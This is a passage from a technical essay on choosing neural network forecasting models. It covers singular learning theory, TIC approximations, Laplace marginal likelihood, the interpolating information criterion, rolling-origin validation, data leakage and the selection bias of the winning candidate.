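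Watanabe points out that WAIC and WBIC allow larger models than AIC and BIC do when the model is singular. This helps a forecaster if no candidate is exactly right, but it makes the criteria less reliable for finding a true model of finite size. The choice between WAIC and WBIC is therefore similar to the choice between AIC and BIC.

WAIC and WBIC normally need separate sets of posterior draws. Hayashi and colleagues derived an equation that approximates WAIC from the draws used for WBIC. But its error for the total loss can be of order √ln n, which is about 2.6 with 1,000 observations. An ordinary parameter adds a penalty of 1 on that scale, so the approximation may be too rough to distinguish models with similar scores.

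### Estimating the coefficient for a trained network

Sampling all the plausible weights of a large network isn't feasible, but sampling near the trained weights can be. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version of λ for the neighbourhood of one solution and estimate it by

λ̂ = (n/ln n) × (average training loss of nearby samples − training loss at the trained weights)

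Their sampler starts at the trained weights and takes thousands of small steps. Each step moves the weights to reduce the loss on a random batch of data, pulls them back towards the starting point and adds random noise. If there are 50,000 observations and the average loss settles 0.1 above its starting value, λ̂ is about 462, the same as for a regular model with 924 parameters, however many weights the network has.

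Unlike effective dimensionality, the exact local coefficient doesn't change when one rescales the weights in a way that preserves the forecasts. But the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small or too few, the estimate tends to be too low. If the steps are too large, it can be too high or the calculation can break down. The estimate can be negative if the sampler finds a lower loss than the trained network has, which is a particular risk after early stopping.

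Lau and colleagues checked the estimates on more than 500 deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear functions. Exact coefficients for these networks became available in 2024. The estimates followed the exact values closely for networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights. The conditions were favourable because the networks themselves had generated the data with almost no noise, and the researchers adjusted the sampler for each range of sizes.

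*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compares five samplers on similar networks. The most accurate one scales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients. The paper also explains that the standard proofs that samplers converge don't apply, because they limit how fast the gradient can grow, and the gradient of a deep linear network with two or more layers grows too fast. The evidence that the estimates work is therefore empirical, and the best of it comes from networks much simpler than those used for forecasting.

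Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large non-linear network, so researchers can only compare estimates with each other. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Settings that gave a lower estimated coefficient also gave higher test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. The networks all had the same number of weights, so comparing k could not have distinguished between them. But the experiment compared versions of one network on one set of images, so it doesn't show that λ̂ can rank different kinds of model.

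### What the theory assumes

Watanabe's criteria describe a posterior distribution, while a forecaster usually has a single trained network. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that long training by gradient descent, with suitable settings, visits weights with frequencies that roughly follow a posterior, but favours regions the algorithm can easily reach. Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, objects that neither training nor sampling usually runs long enough to reach the distribution the theory requires. Ohzeki proposes a learning coefficient that depends on the algorithm and the computing budget as well as the model. The proposal is theoretical so far and assumes that the distribution of weights at the end of training has a convenient mathematical form.

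The theory also describes what happens as n grows while the model stays fixed. The error in standard estimates of λ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√ln n, so going from 1,000 observations to a million reduces it by about 29 per cent. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) proposes an estimator that has lower bias and variance in simulations but converges at the same slow rate. The paper tests it on a normal distribution and a mixture of two Poisson distributions, not on neural networks.

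The theory also requires all the best parameter values to give the same predictive distribution, and it limits how much the log-likelihood can vary from one observation to another near those values. Both conditions hold if the model can reproduce the true process exactly. According to Watanabe, a singular model that can't do so generally violates the limit on variation. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the conditions are reasonable for real data.

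The most serious limitation for forecasters is that the theorems assume independent observations. AIC's derivation extends to a time series if the model gives the correct distribution for each next value, and a similar argument might work for these theorems. But Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues say that extending them beyond independent data is an open research problem.

Dependence also makes it unclear how to run the sampler, because its inverse temperature and the weight it gives to the data both depend on n. In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 products, n could be anywhere from 96 to 96,000, depending on how closely the products' sales move together. The factor n/ln n could therefore range from 21 to about 8,400. At the higher value, the sampler's average loss would stay about 400 times closer to the minimum than at the lower value, and the sampler could easily miss how the loss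 behaves further away.

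## Corrected criteria for large networks and what they cost

AIC and BIC can be corrected by sampling a network's weights or by computing the matrices in the original derivations. TIC's penalty is the trace of H⁻¹C, where H measures the curvature of the loss and C the noise in its gradients. Each matrix has one row and one column per weight. For the 145-weight network in the earlier examples, H has 21,025 entries, and inverting it takes about three million arithmetic steps. With 100 million weights, H has 10¹⁶ entries and fills 40,000 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Inverting it takes about 10²⁴ steps, which would take about 30 years at 10¹⁵ steps a second.

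The exact calculation takes too much memory even for small image classifiers. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* that one such classifier, ResNet-8, would need about 200 terabytes, or 2,500 times the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

Even with enough memory, H can't be inverted when the loss has flat directions. Thomas and colleagues ignore every eigenvalue of H below a fixed fraction of the largest. Naganuma and colleagues instead add a small constant z to the diagonal of H. If C equals H, the trace becomes the effective dimensionality described earlier. A direction with curvature 0.001 counts as half a parameter when z is 0.001 and as an eleventh of one when z is 0.01. A large network can have millions of such directions, so the choice of z can determine most of the penalty.

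The penalty also fails when a network fits its training data exactly. With squared error, the gradient for each observation is proportional to its residual. If all the residuals are zero, the estimate of C from the training data is zero too, and the penalty disappears just when the network has fitted all the noise. Naganuma and colleagues avoid this by estimating the penalty on validation data, but that gives up the advantage of using every observation for the fit.

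### Making the matrices smaller

The simplest shortcut keeps only the diagonals of the two matrices, as if the weights didn't interact. The trace becomes a sum of k ratios, Σ Cⱼⱼ/Hⱼⱼ, and the computation grows in proportion to k instead of k³. A block-diagonal version keeps the interactions within each layer and drops those between layers.

Another shortcut replaces H with the Fisher information matrix F, the average product of the gradients when the model itself generates the outcomes. F requires only first derivatives. Naganuma and colleagues treat F and H as equal for classifiers with ReLU nodes, although this is guaranteed only for entries that link weights in the same layer. To save more time, they generate one random outcome per observation instead of averaging over all the classes.

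One can also estimate the trace of H from random vectors, without storing H. Let v be a vector whose k entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the product vᵀHv, the diagonal entries of H add up and the others cancel on average, so the expected value is the trace. Calculating Hv takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

This method gives the traces of H and C separately, but not the trace of H⁻¹C. Naganuma and colleagues therefore also use the ratio tr(C)/tr(H), which is a lower bound on the diagonal version of the penalty. In a correct model C equals H, so the ratio is always 1, while the correct penalty is k, the number of parameters. The ratio therefore can't measure the size of the generalisation gap, though it might still rank different fits of the same network.

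These shortcuts are much faster than the exact calculation. On one graphics processor, the diagonal version with F took 13 seconds for VGG-16, an image classifier with about 134 million weights. The exact calculation with H took up to 105 seconds for networks with no more than 720 weights. *COCKPIT* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021) describes a monitoring tool that displays a diagonal TIC estimate while a network trains, at well under twice the normal running time.

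### The neural tangent kernel regime

TIC's derivation assumes that the loss is close to a quadratic with a single minimum. Training a very wide network can resemble this. Let θ₀ be the random starting weights and f(x, θ) the network's forecast. For small changes in the weights,

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

This is a linear regression with k predictors, which are the gradients at the start of training. In a sufficiently wide network, each weight changes so little that the linear approximation can hold until training ends. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the matrix of inner products between the gradients for different observations. A network is in the NTK regime if this matrix stays almost constant during training. Outside the regime, the hidden nodes adapt to the data, the gradients change, and the approximation fails.

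Naganuma and colleagues argue that TIC is valid in the NTK regime because training then leads to a unique, well-behaved solution. This argument is incomplete, because a linear model with more weights than observations still has infinitely many exact fits, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. TIC also requires many observations per parameter. The earlier regression with 1,000 predictors and 100 observations is exactly linear, yet noise adds only 0.11σ² to its squared error, while TIC's approximation implies 10σ². The support for TIC in large networks therefore comes from experiments.

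### A test on more than 5,000 networks

Thomas and colleagues made the first such tests, on two-layer networks with at most a few hundred weights. Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks, covering 15 combinations of 12 architectures and four image datasets. Within each combination they varied settings such as the learning rate and momentum, then calculated the correlation between the TIC estimate and the generalisation gap.

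The table gives some of their results for the cheap ratio tr(C)/tr(F). Skip connections add a layer's input to its output.

| Network | Images | Weights per observation | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | Shrunken digits | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Three layers, skip connections | Shrunken digits | 0.02 | −0.19 |
| Wider version of the row above | Shrunken digits | 13.9 | 0.83 |
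| Three linear layers, skip connections | Shrunken digits | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Six layers | Digits | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

Except for the linear network, the ratio followed the gap only when there were more weights than observations. Naganuma and colleagues take this as evidence that TIC works near the NTK regime and fails outside it. But they acknowledge that the number of weights per observation is only a rough sign of that regime. They did not measure how much the gradients changed during training, so some of the large networks may have been well outside it.

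The failure in the first row is surprising, because that network had about 50 observations per weight, which should suit TIC. The full trace with F also gave a negative correlation, −0.62, so using the more easily computed ratio doesn't explain the failure. One possible reason is that training stopped far from the minimum in some settings, where a network can have noisy gradients and a small gap at the same time.

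Each correlation compares different ways of training one architecture on one dataset. The results therefore don't show that TIC can be used to choose between architectures, which is closer to how forecasters use AIC. The networks also had no batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using each batch of data, and no data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Both are common and can move training away from the NTK regime.

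Naganuma and colleagues also tried TIC for tuning. They trained ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 with many settings at once and dropped the worst performers at intervals. When they used TIC to decide which to drop, they kept the setting that eventually did best, whereas with validation loss they dropped it and ended with the third best. The result is encouraging but comes from a single experiment.

A larger benchmark that Naganuma also worked on, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), compared AIC, TIC, WAIC and many other measures on three types of image classifier, using both clean and corrupted test images. The results were more mixed, with information criteria giving useful rankings in some settings but no family of measures proving reliable in all of them. Nakai and colleagues also warn that a small gap doesn't imply high accuracy. A network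 that has learned nothing has no gap, because it does equally badly on old and new data.

There may be no universal correction. Naganuma and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gastpar and colleagues that no bound based only on training data can be tight for every overparameterised learning method and every data source. The proof covers guaranteed bounds, not estimates such as TIC, but it suggests that any such estimate will work only under certain conditions.

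### The marginal likelihood of a large network

BIC drops every term of Laplace's approximation that doesn't grow with n. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, put those terms back. Their prior for the weights is normal with mean zero and precision δ (one divided by the variance), which has the same effect on training as weight decay. Let hⱼ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. If all the weights share one δ, the approximation becomes

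ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ ln L(θ̂) − (δ/2)‖θ̂‖² − ½ Σ ln(1 + hⱼ/δ)

where θ̂ minimises the training loss plus the weight decay term. The last term takes the place of BIC's penalty. With 1,000 observations, an average curvature of 1 and δ = 1, a direction costs ½ ln 1,001, or 3.45, almost exactly what BIC charges per parameter. A flat direction costs nothing, whereas BIC would charge the full amount.

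Immer and colleagues replace the second derivatives with products of first derivatives, which rules out negative curvature. They then simplify the matrix one layer at a time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix has 10¹² entries. A Kronecker approximation builds this block from two matrices with a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. Multiplying each eigenvalue of one matrix by each eigenvalue of the other gives approximate values of hⱼ for the layer.

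The method runs alongside ordinary training:

1. Train the weights as usual for several passes through the data, typically five to ten for larger networks.
2. Estimate the marginal likelihood, then adjust the prior precisions to increase it. Each layer can have its own precision.
3. Repeat until training ends, and use the final estimate to compare architectures.

The method took about twice as long as a single training run and can tune hundreds of settings. Cross-validation could have tried only two settings in that time. The method matched or beat cross-validated methods on six of eight standard regression datasets. Its worst failure was on a small yacht dataset, where one version had an average test loss of 5.89, compared with 1.01 for the best cross-validated method.

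Immer and colleagues then compared about 40 architectures on each of three image datasets. The rank correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Unlike the TIC results, these figures cover networks of different sizes and types. But the CIFAR networks ranged from very narrow to fairly wide, and a score can rank such a varied group well without separating networks that perform similarly.

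### Does a high marginal likelihood mean good forecasts?

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicts the data starting from its prior, whereas a forecaster wants to know how well the model will predict after learning from those data.

Suppose model A has a loss of 1.0 on every observation. Model B starts with a vague prior and has a loss of 5.0 on each of the first ten observations, but 0.9 on each after that. After 100 observations, the total losses are 100 for A and 131 for B, so the marginal likelihood favours A by a factor of e³¹. B has forecast better than A since the eleventh observation, but its total loss stays above A's until observation 410.

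Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms. Without the first ten here, B wins by 81 to 90. They expect the conditional version to help most with small datasets, because the early terms matter less as data accumulate. For a time series in date order, it scores a model fitted to earlier data on its forecasts of later data.

Laplace's method can also fail when the likelihood has many identical peaks, because it counts only one of them. For example, if a parameter w affects the data only through sin w, the peaks repeat at regular intervals. Doubling the range of a uniform prior on w doubles the number of peaks and leaves the true marginal likelihood about the same, but it halves the Laplace estimate. A similar error arises in neural networks, where many equivalent settings of the weights give the same output. In a network with 1,000 tanh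 nodes, counting these settings adds about 6,600 to the log marginal likelihood, so leaving them out can distort a comparison of networks with different widths.

Lotfi and colleagues also report that, across trained architectures, the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with accuracy on new data. They conclude that the Laplace version is poorly suited to choosing between architectures, but accept that the marginal likelihood is good for testing fixed hypotheses and often works for tuning.

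There are two theoretical arguments for using the marginal likelihood. Immer and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Fong and Holmes showing that it is a form of cross-validation on the training data. But it averages over held-out sets of every size, including those that leave almost no data for training, so the objection about early forecasts still applies. The other argument is a theorem that turns the marginal likelihood into an upper bound on expected error. Lotfi and colleagues accept this connection but deny that it justifies using the marginal likelihood to select models. They are right, because a model with a smaller upper bound can still have a larger error.

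### The interpolating information criterion

*The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) derives a score for networks that fit their training data exactly. It groups the possible weights by the forecasts they produce for the n training observations. The prior for the k weights then implies a prior for those n forecasts, which defines the paper's "dual model". Both models have the same marginal likelihood, but the dual has only n unknowns. Under suitable conditions the dual model is also smooth, so Laplace's method works. As the noise in the model shrinks to zero, the marginal likelihood becomes the dual prior's density at the observed outcomes.

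In linear regression this density is easy to calculate. Let X be the table of predictors, with n rows and k columns, and give each coefficient an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance τ. The outcomes y = Xθ are then normal with covariance τXXᵀ. If θ* is the minimum-norm exact fit, minus twice the log density is

n ln(2πτ) + ln det(XXᵀ) + ‖θ*‖²/τ

The value of τ that makes this smallest is ‖θ*‖²/n. Substituting it, dividing by n and dropping the constants gives the interpolating information criterion (IIC). BIC for an ordinary regression, also divided by n, stands below it for comparison:

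IIC = 2 ln‖θ*‖ + (1/n) ln det(XXᵀ) − ln n

BIC/n = 2 ln‖y − ŷ‖ + (k/n) ln n − ln n

The residuals are all zero in an exact fit, so IIC uses the size of the coefficients instead. The determinant replaces the parameter count k. The units of the predictors don't affect IIC. Doubling every predictor halves the coefficients, which lowers the first term by 2 ln 2, but the doubling also raises the second term by the same amount.

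The earlier example of double descent shows how IIC behaves. It has 100 observations, but the outcomes are now pure noise, unrelated to any predictor. The last column is the average IIC minus the value it approaches as k goes to infinity, calculated from the distribution of random normal predictors.

| Predictors | Added error from noise, in units of σ² | IIC above its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 11 | 1.62 |
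| 200 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

IIC ranks the three models correctly, although a penalty proportional to k would reverse the order.

For a neural network, the first term measures how much less probable the fitted weights are under the prior than the weights at its peak. The second term replaces X with the derivatives of the forecasts with respect to the weights, so XXᵀ becomes the neural tangent kernel at the fitted weights. This term is larger when small changes in the weights change the forecasts more. A third term compares the prior's curvature along the surface of exact fits with its curvature at its peak.

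The kernel takes little memory for a short series. With 1,000 observations and one output, it has a million entries, however many weights the network has. The curvature term is much harder to store because its matrix has k − n rows and columns. This term vanishes in linear regression with a normal prior, which is why the formula above is so simple.

Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the linear version on 1,000 images of digits at a time, with random nonlinear functions of the pixels as predictors. BIC for the smaller models and IIC for the larger ones together reproduced the double descent in test error, except near the point where k equals n.

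Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, extended the criterion to exact fits that minimise other measures of coefficient size, such as the sum of absolute values. They tested it with random features on seven image datasets and one dataset of face and mouth temperatures. The rank correlation between IIC and test error was above 0.93 on all the image datasets and about 0.8 on the temperatures. These correlations are limited evidence, because if test error falls steadily as predictors are added, any score that also falls steadily gets a perfect rank correlation. A comparison on the temperature data is more informative, because with polynomial predictors, which forecast poorly, IIC stopped falling and followed the test error instead.

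If the fit minimises the sum of cubed absolute coefficients, the extension's formula works only up to three predictors per observation. The original criterion, IIC, requires the network to fit exactly and its weights to be the most probable exact fit under the prior, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Forecasters often stop training early to avoid an exact fit, and IIC doesn't apply to the resulting network.

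### Langevin functional variance

WAIC's penalty, the functional variance, doesn't require inverting H. According to Naganuma and colleagues, Okuno and Yano showed in 2023 that it describes the generalisation gap even in overparameterised models where the classical theory fails. They estimate it from a series of small, noisy gradient steps, like those used for the local learning coefficient, and call the result the Langevin functional variance. The estimate needs only first derivatives, but it takes many more passes through the network than a diagonal TIC estimate, and the sampler has to explore the weights well.

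The table compares the methods.

| Method | Main conditions | Extra computation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact TIC | One curved minimum, many observations per weight | Two matrices with k² entries each | Mixed, on networks with up to 720 weights |
| Diagonal TIC or trace ratio | As above, with little interaction between weights | Seconds for 134 million weights | Ranks training settings within large image classifiers |
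| Laplace marginal likelihood | One dominant peak, a suitable prior | About one more training run | Ranked architectures well in one study, but can rank them badly |
| IIC | An exact fit, the most probable under the prior | A matrix with n² entries, plus a curvature matrix if the model is nonlinear | Experiments on linear models |
| Langevin functional variance | Noisy steps that represent the posterior | Many gradient steps | A theoretical result for overparameterised models |

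### Applying them to forecasts

None of the experiments described here tested a forecasting network on time series. Immer and colleagues suggest that the marginal likelihood could help when validation data are unavailable, for example when conditions change over time. That seems to describe forecasting, but their method assumes independent observations.

For the firm with 1,000 products, that assumption could lead to networks that are too large. If the software counts each monthly value once for every window that forecasts it, it multiplies any improvement in fit by about 12, but the Laplace penalty for a well-determined direction rises by only ½ ln 12, or 1.24. A diagonal TIC estimate calculated from individual gradients has a different fault, because it leaves out the covariances between months and products.

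## Testing on later data instead

Forecasters who train their own networks usually choose between them by measuring how well each one forecasts data from after its training period. They divide the history by date into training, validation and test periods, in that order. They fit each network's weights on the training period, compare the networks on the validation period, and use the test period only once, to measure how well the chosen network forecasts. They can't use the validation period for this too, because the chosen network's low validation error is partly due to luck.

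### A dated example

Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, forecast the hourly electricity use of a university building in Delft one day ahead. Their data run from September 2022 to March 2024. One of their models was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a recurrent network with memory cells that can carry information across many time steps. The procedure for this network was:

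1. Set aside the last 57 days, from early February to 30 March 2024, for testing. Set aside the 90 days before them, starting in early November 2023, for validation.
2. Take one combination of settings, such as the number of hidden nodes and the number of past hours the network reads. On the eve of the first validation day, train the network on the previous 365 days and forecast the next 24 hours.
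3. Move both ends of the training window forward by a day, train again and forecast the next day. Continue through all 90 validation days, which gives 2,160 hourly errors.
4. Do the same for each of 72 combinations of settings, and keep the combination with the lowest root mean squared error.
5. Freeze those settings and carry on through the 57 test days, still retraining every day. Report the errors on these days.

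This is rolling-origin evaluation, in which the origin is the date of each forecast. The 365-day training window here is a sliding window, whereas an expanding window keeps its starting date and grows. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) used an expanding window to forecast US unemployment a month ahead, with training data starting in 1960. They made their first forecast in January 1980, then added a month of data, retrained and forecast again. They used forecasts for months up to the end of 1999 for validation and later ones for testing.

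According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer expanding windows, especially for short series, because these windows use the whole history. A sliding window makes sense when the series has changed so much that old data would mislead the model.

The spacing of the origins affects what the scores measure. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses 48 origins a week apart and, from each one, forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses. The forecast periods overlap, so the 54,720 forecasts cover fewer than 14,000 distinct values. Every origin is a Sunday, so the one-day-ahead scores cover only Mondays.

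### Architecture, tuning and stopping time

A forecaster can use validation error to choose the architecture (the number of layers and nodes), the tuning settings (such as the strength of weight decay) and when to stop training. Comparing architectures and settings requires separate training runs, but early stopping happens within a run. The software normally stops training once the validation error hasn't improved for a set number of passes through the data, called the patience, and then restores the weights that gave the lowest error. If the errors after successive passes are 1.00, 0.80, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.74, and the patience is two, training stops after the fifth pass and the software restores the weights from the third.

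Vasulkar and colleagues used the last 10 per cent of the training sequences in each window, not the 90 validation days, to decide when to stop training. Each decision therefore used only data that a forecaster would have had on that date.

Chi and colleagues tried networks with up to two hidden layers, several widths and activation functions, and 40 strengths of weight decay, which made 760 distinct combinations for each quantile they forecast. They gave each combination a complexity index, which is 0 for a constant forecast and about 1 for a network without weight decay. The table shows their results for the 95th percentile of the monthly change in unemployment, as differences from the loss of a constant forecast.

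| Complexity | Validation loss, 1980–1999 | Test loss, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20% | −17% |
| 0.2 | −20% | −29% |
| 0.5 | +13% | −21% |
| 1.0 | +36% | +30% |

The networks in the last row could fit the training data almost perfectly, so in-sample error would have favoured them, but validation correctly ruled them out. Validation was less good at separating similar values, and put 0.1 slightly ahead of 0.2, which did better in the test period. The standard errors of these figures range from about 7 to 20 percentage points, so neither period is enough to identify the exact best value.

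### What a validation score doesn't require

Most of AIC's assumptions serve to justify its estimate of the gap between training error and error on new data. A validation score measures the error on new data directly. If the forecaster fixed the network before seeing the validation data, the average validation loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on further data, provided the process generating the data stays the same. This holds regardless of whether training reached a minimum, whether other weights would give the same forecasts, or how many weights the network has.

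The LSTM that Vasulkar and colleagues selected has one layer of 64 units. A layer of that size has nearly 17,000 weights, about twice the number of hours in the training window. The validation error is measured in kilowatt-hours and needs no adjustment for the number of weights.

Validation can also compare very different models by the same measure of error. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) describes choosing both ARIMA orders and machine-learning settings by squared percentage error on 12 successive 12-week blocks. AIC can't compare ARIMA models with different orders of differencing, let alone an ARIMA model with a neural network fitted to percentage errors.

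The forecaster can also choose the horizon and error measure that matter to her. Vasulkar and colleagues scored forecasts for all 24 hours of the next day, because a building operator plans a day at a time. Chi and colleagues validated each network with the quantile loss it was trained on.

*How to select an objective function using information theory* (Hodson, Over and colleagues, 2022) says that cross-validation is popular because information criteria are difficult or impossible to compute for deep networks. Only the corrected versions of the criteria are that hard to compute. The paper also suggests a useful way to combine the two methods. A forecaster can train the network on one part of the data, then use AIC on the held-out part to choose an error distribution. AIC's penalty is about right here because only the distribution's one or two parameters are fitted to the held-out data.

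### The cost of repeated training

The LSTM in Delft required 6,480 training runs, one for each of 72 combinations on each of 90 validation days. Plain AIC would have required 72 runs, and the Laplace marginal likelihood would have taken about as much computation as 144 runs.

Few forecasters retrain that often. Avanzi, Lambrianidis and colleagues (2026) say in *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* that five to ten windows are usual. Even that many could add days or weeks to their work on insurance claims, so they used a single validation period. They split the claims by settlement date, which would have trained the network mostly on quick claims, since those tend to settle first. To reduce this bias, they moved a random fifth of the validation claims into the training set.

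Chi and colleagues saved time by starting each month's training from the previous month's weights. The first fit took 500 passes through the data and each later one took 100. Over the 20 years of validation, this comes to about 24,000 passes per combination instead of 120,000.

Withholding data hurts short series most. In the earlier example with 60 monthly values, setting aside a second year for validation leaves 36 for training. The forecaster can retrain the chosen network on all 60 before using it, but she will have chosen its settings using a network trained on only 36. A short test period may also be unrepresentative, like the 57 days in Delft, which included no summer.

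Scores from so few days are also noisy. The most accurate model in the Delft test, a pretrained network, had an average absolute error 11 per cent lower than that of XGBoost, a popular form of boosted decision trees. But when Vasulkar and colleagues resampled the test days, the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 5.1 kilowatt-hours in the network's favour to 0.1 in XGBoost's, so 57 days were too few to rank the best two models. They were enough to show that the LSTM was less accurate than XGBoost. Its error was 8.4 kilowatt-hours higher, with an interval from 3.5 to 13.5.

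### How often testing finds the best model

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, compared ten ways of testing forecasting models, using 3,111 series, most of them daily, and 50 candidate models for each. With each method, they chose a model using the first 70 per cent of a series, then compared its error on the remaining 30 per cent with that of the candidate that did best there. The table gives results for seven of the methods. The loss is the typical percentage by which the chosen model's root mean squared error exceeded the best candidate's.

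| Method | Best model found | Loss, all series | Loss, under 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split by date | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |
| Repeated splits at random dates | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Expanding window | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Expanding window, early blocks left out | 9% | 0.35% | 1.39% |
| Sliding window | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% |
| Cross-validation in unshuffled blocks | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
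| Cross-validation, shuffled | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |

Every method usually missed the best of the 50 candidate models, though picking at random would have found it only 2 per cent of the time. The misses added little forecast error. Many of the candidates were variants of the same algorithm and probably forecast almost equally well. A single split did worst, and on short series its choices added nearly a percentage point more error than those of the alternatives. All the methods made large errors on some series.

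The sliding window did slightly worse than the expanding one, but the study tested an extreme version that trained on only a tenth of the available data each time. The study is also a limited guide to large networks, because its networks had at most 15 nodes in a layer and it scored only one-step forecasts. It didn't include AIC, and its series had to be far longer than the business series for which forecasters most often use AICc.

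A single split can also give a misleading picture of one model. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, forecast air pollution in the Spanish city of Elche. On a single test year, 2023, XGBoost's error was 23 to 30 per cent lower than a no-change forecast's at every horizon from one to seven days. In a rolling-origin evaluation over 2020–2023, its one-day-ahead error averaged 19 per cent higher than the no-change forecast's, and it failed to beat that forecast in 34 of 47 months. A seasonal ARIMA model was better than XGBoost at every horizon.

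The title overstates this result. The study reports no single-split score for the ARIMA model, so there was no earlier ranking to reverse. The two evaluations also cover different years, and XGBoost had less training data in the early years. Still, one good year was weak evidence that XGBoost would do well in others.

### When later data leak into training

The good showing of shuffled cross-validation is surprising, because it trains models on data from after the dates they forecast. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that this generally biases the scores. Write an observation as μ + ε, where μ is the predictable part and ε the error, with variance σ². Let μ̃ be the forecast from a model fitted to all the other observations. Then

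expected squared error = σ² + E(μ − μ̃)² − 2E(μ̃ε)

The choice between models should depend on the second term. The third is zero if the observations are independent. In an autoregression, however, each value is also a predictor of the next one, which stays in the training data. The error ε therefore affects the fitted coefficients, and through them the forecast of its own observation.

Many researchers had argued that cross-validation is safe if the errors can't be predicted from the past. Lusompa shows that the third term is generally not zero even then, and that it can differ between candidate models and so change which one is chosen. The term shrinks as the series gets longer. It is zero for the last observation in a series and for every forecast in a rolling-origin evaluation, because those forecasts use only earlier data. Lusompa doesn't estimate the size of the bias, but Cerqueira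 and colleagues' results suggest that it seldom matters much for choosing a model when there are at least 500 observations.

Preparing the data carelessly can do more damage. A network learns from windows, each of which pairs a run of past values with the value to forecast. If the forecaster cuts the series into windows before dividing them into training and test sets, some values can end up in both sets. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) measured this effect with an LSTM on 1,462 daily temperatures. In tenfold cross-validation, cutting the windows first made the error look 4 per cent lower for forecasts one day ahead, 19 per cent lower for two days and 21 per cent lower for three. With a single split by date, the difference was always under 5 per cent.

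This pattern makes sense because most test blocks in tenfold cross-validation have training data on both sides, and the windows just after a block contain its values. With a single split by date, nearly all the training windows end before the test outcomes begin. But the study covers one network and one series, and the exact figures are uncertain. With correctly prepared data, the error for two days ahead had a standard deviation of 0.47 over ten runs, about as large as the effect.

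Other inputs can also leak future information. Vasulkar and colleagues left out the number of people in the building that day, which nobody could know in advance, but their main comparison used the actual weather. To check whether this mattered, they gave one model archived weather forecasts instead, and its accuracy changed little.

### The luck of the winner

Suppose 72 candidates forecast equally well, each with an expected squared error of 100 a day and a day-to-day standard deviation of 50. Over 90 independent days, each candidate's average has a standard deviation of 50/√90, or 5.3. The forecaster picks the lowest of 72 such averages, which will almost certainly be well below 100. Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, gives the approximate size of this selection bias for M candidates:

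bias ≈ σ √(2 ln M / T)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one window, and T is the effective number of windows, which is smaller than the actual number if neighbouring errors are correlated. The formula follows from the fact that the lowest of M independent draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln M) standard deviations below the mean when M is large. The table gives the formula's result for this example and the exact value for normal errors.

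| Candidates | Formula, T = 90 | Exact, T = 90 | Formula, T = 30 | Exact, T = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 8.1 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| 72 | 15.4 | 12.6 | 26.7 | 21.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 33.9 | 29.6 |

With 72 candidates and 90 independent days, the winner's validation error would be about 87.4, which is 12.6 below its true error of 100. This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and faster as the effective number of days falls. In practice it is usually smaller, because a hard day raises every candidate's error. If the candidates' daily errors have a correlation of 0.9, the bias drops to about 4.

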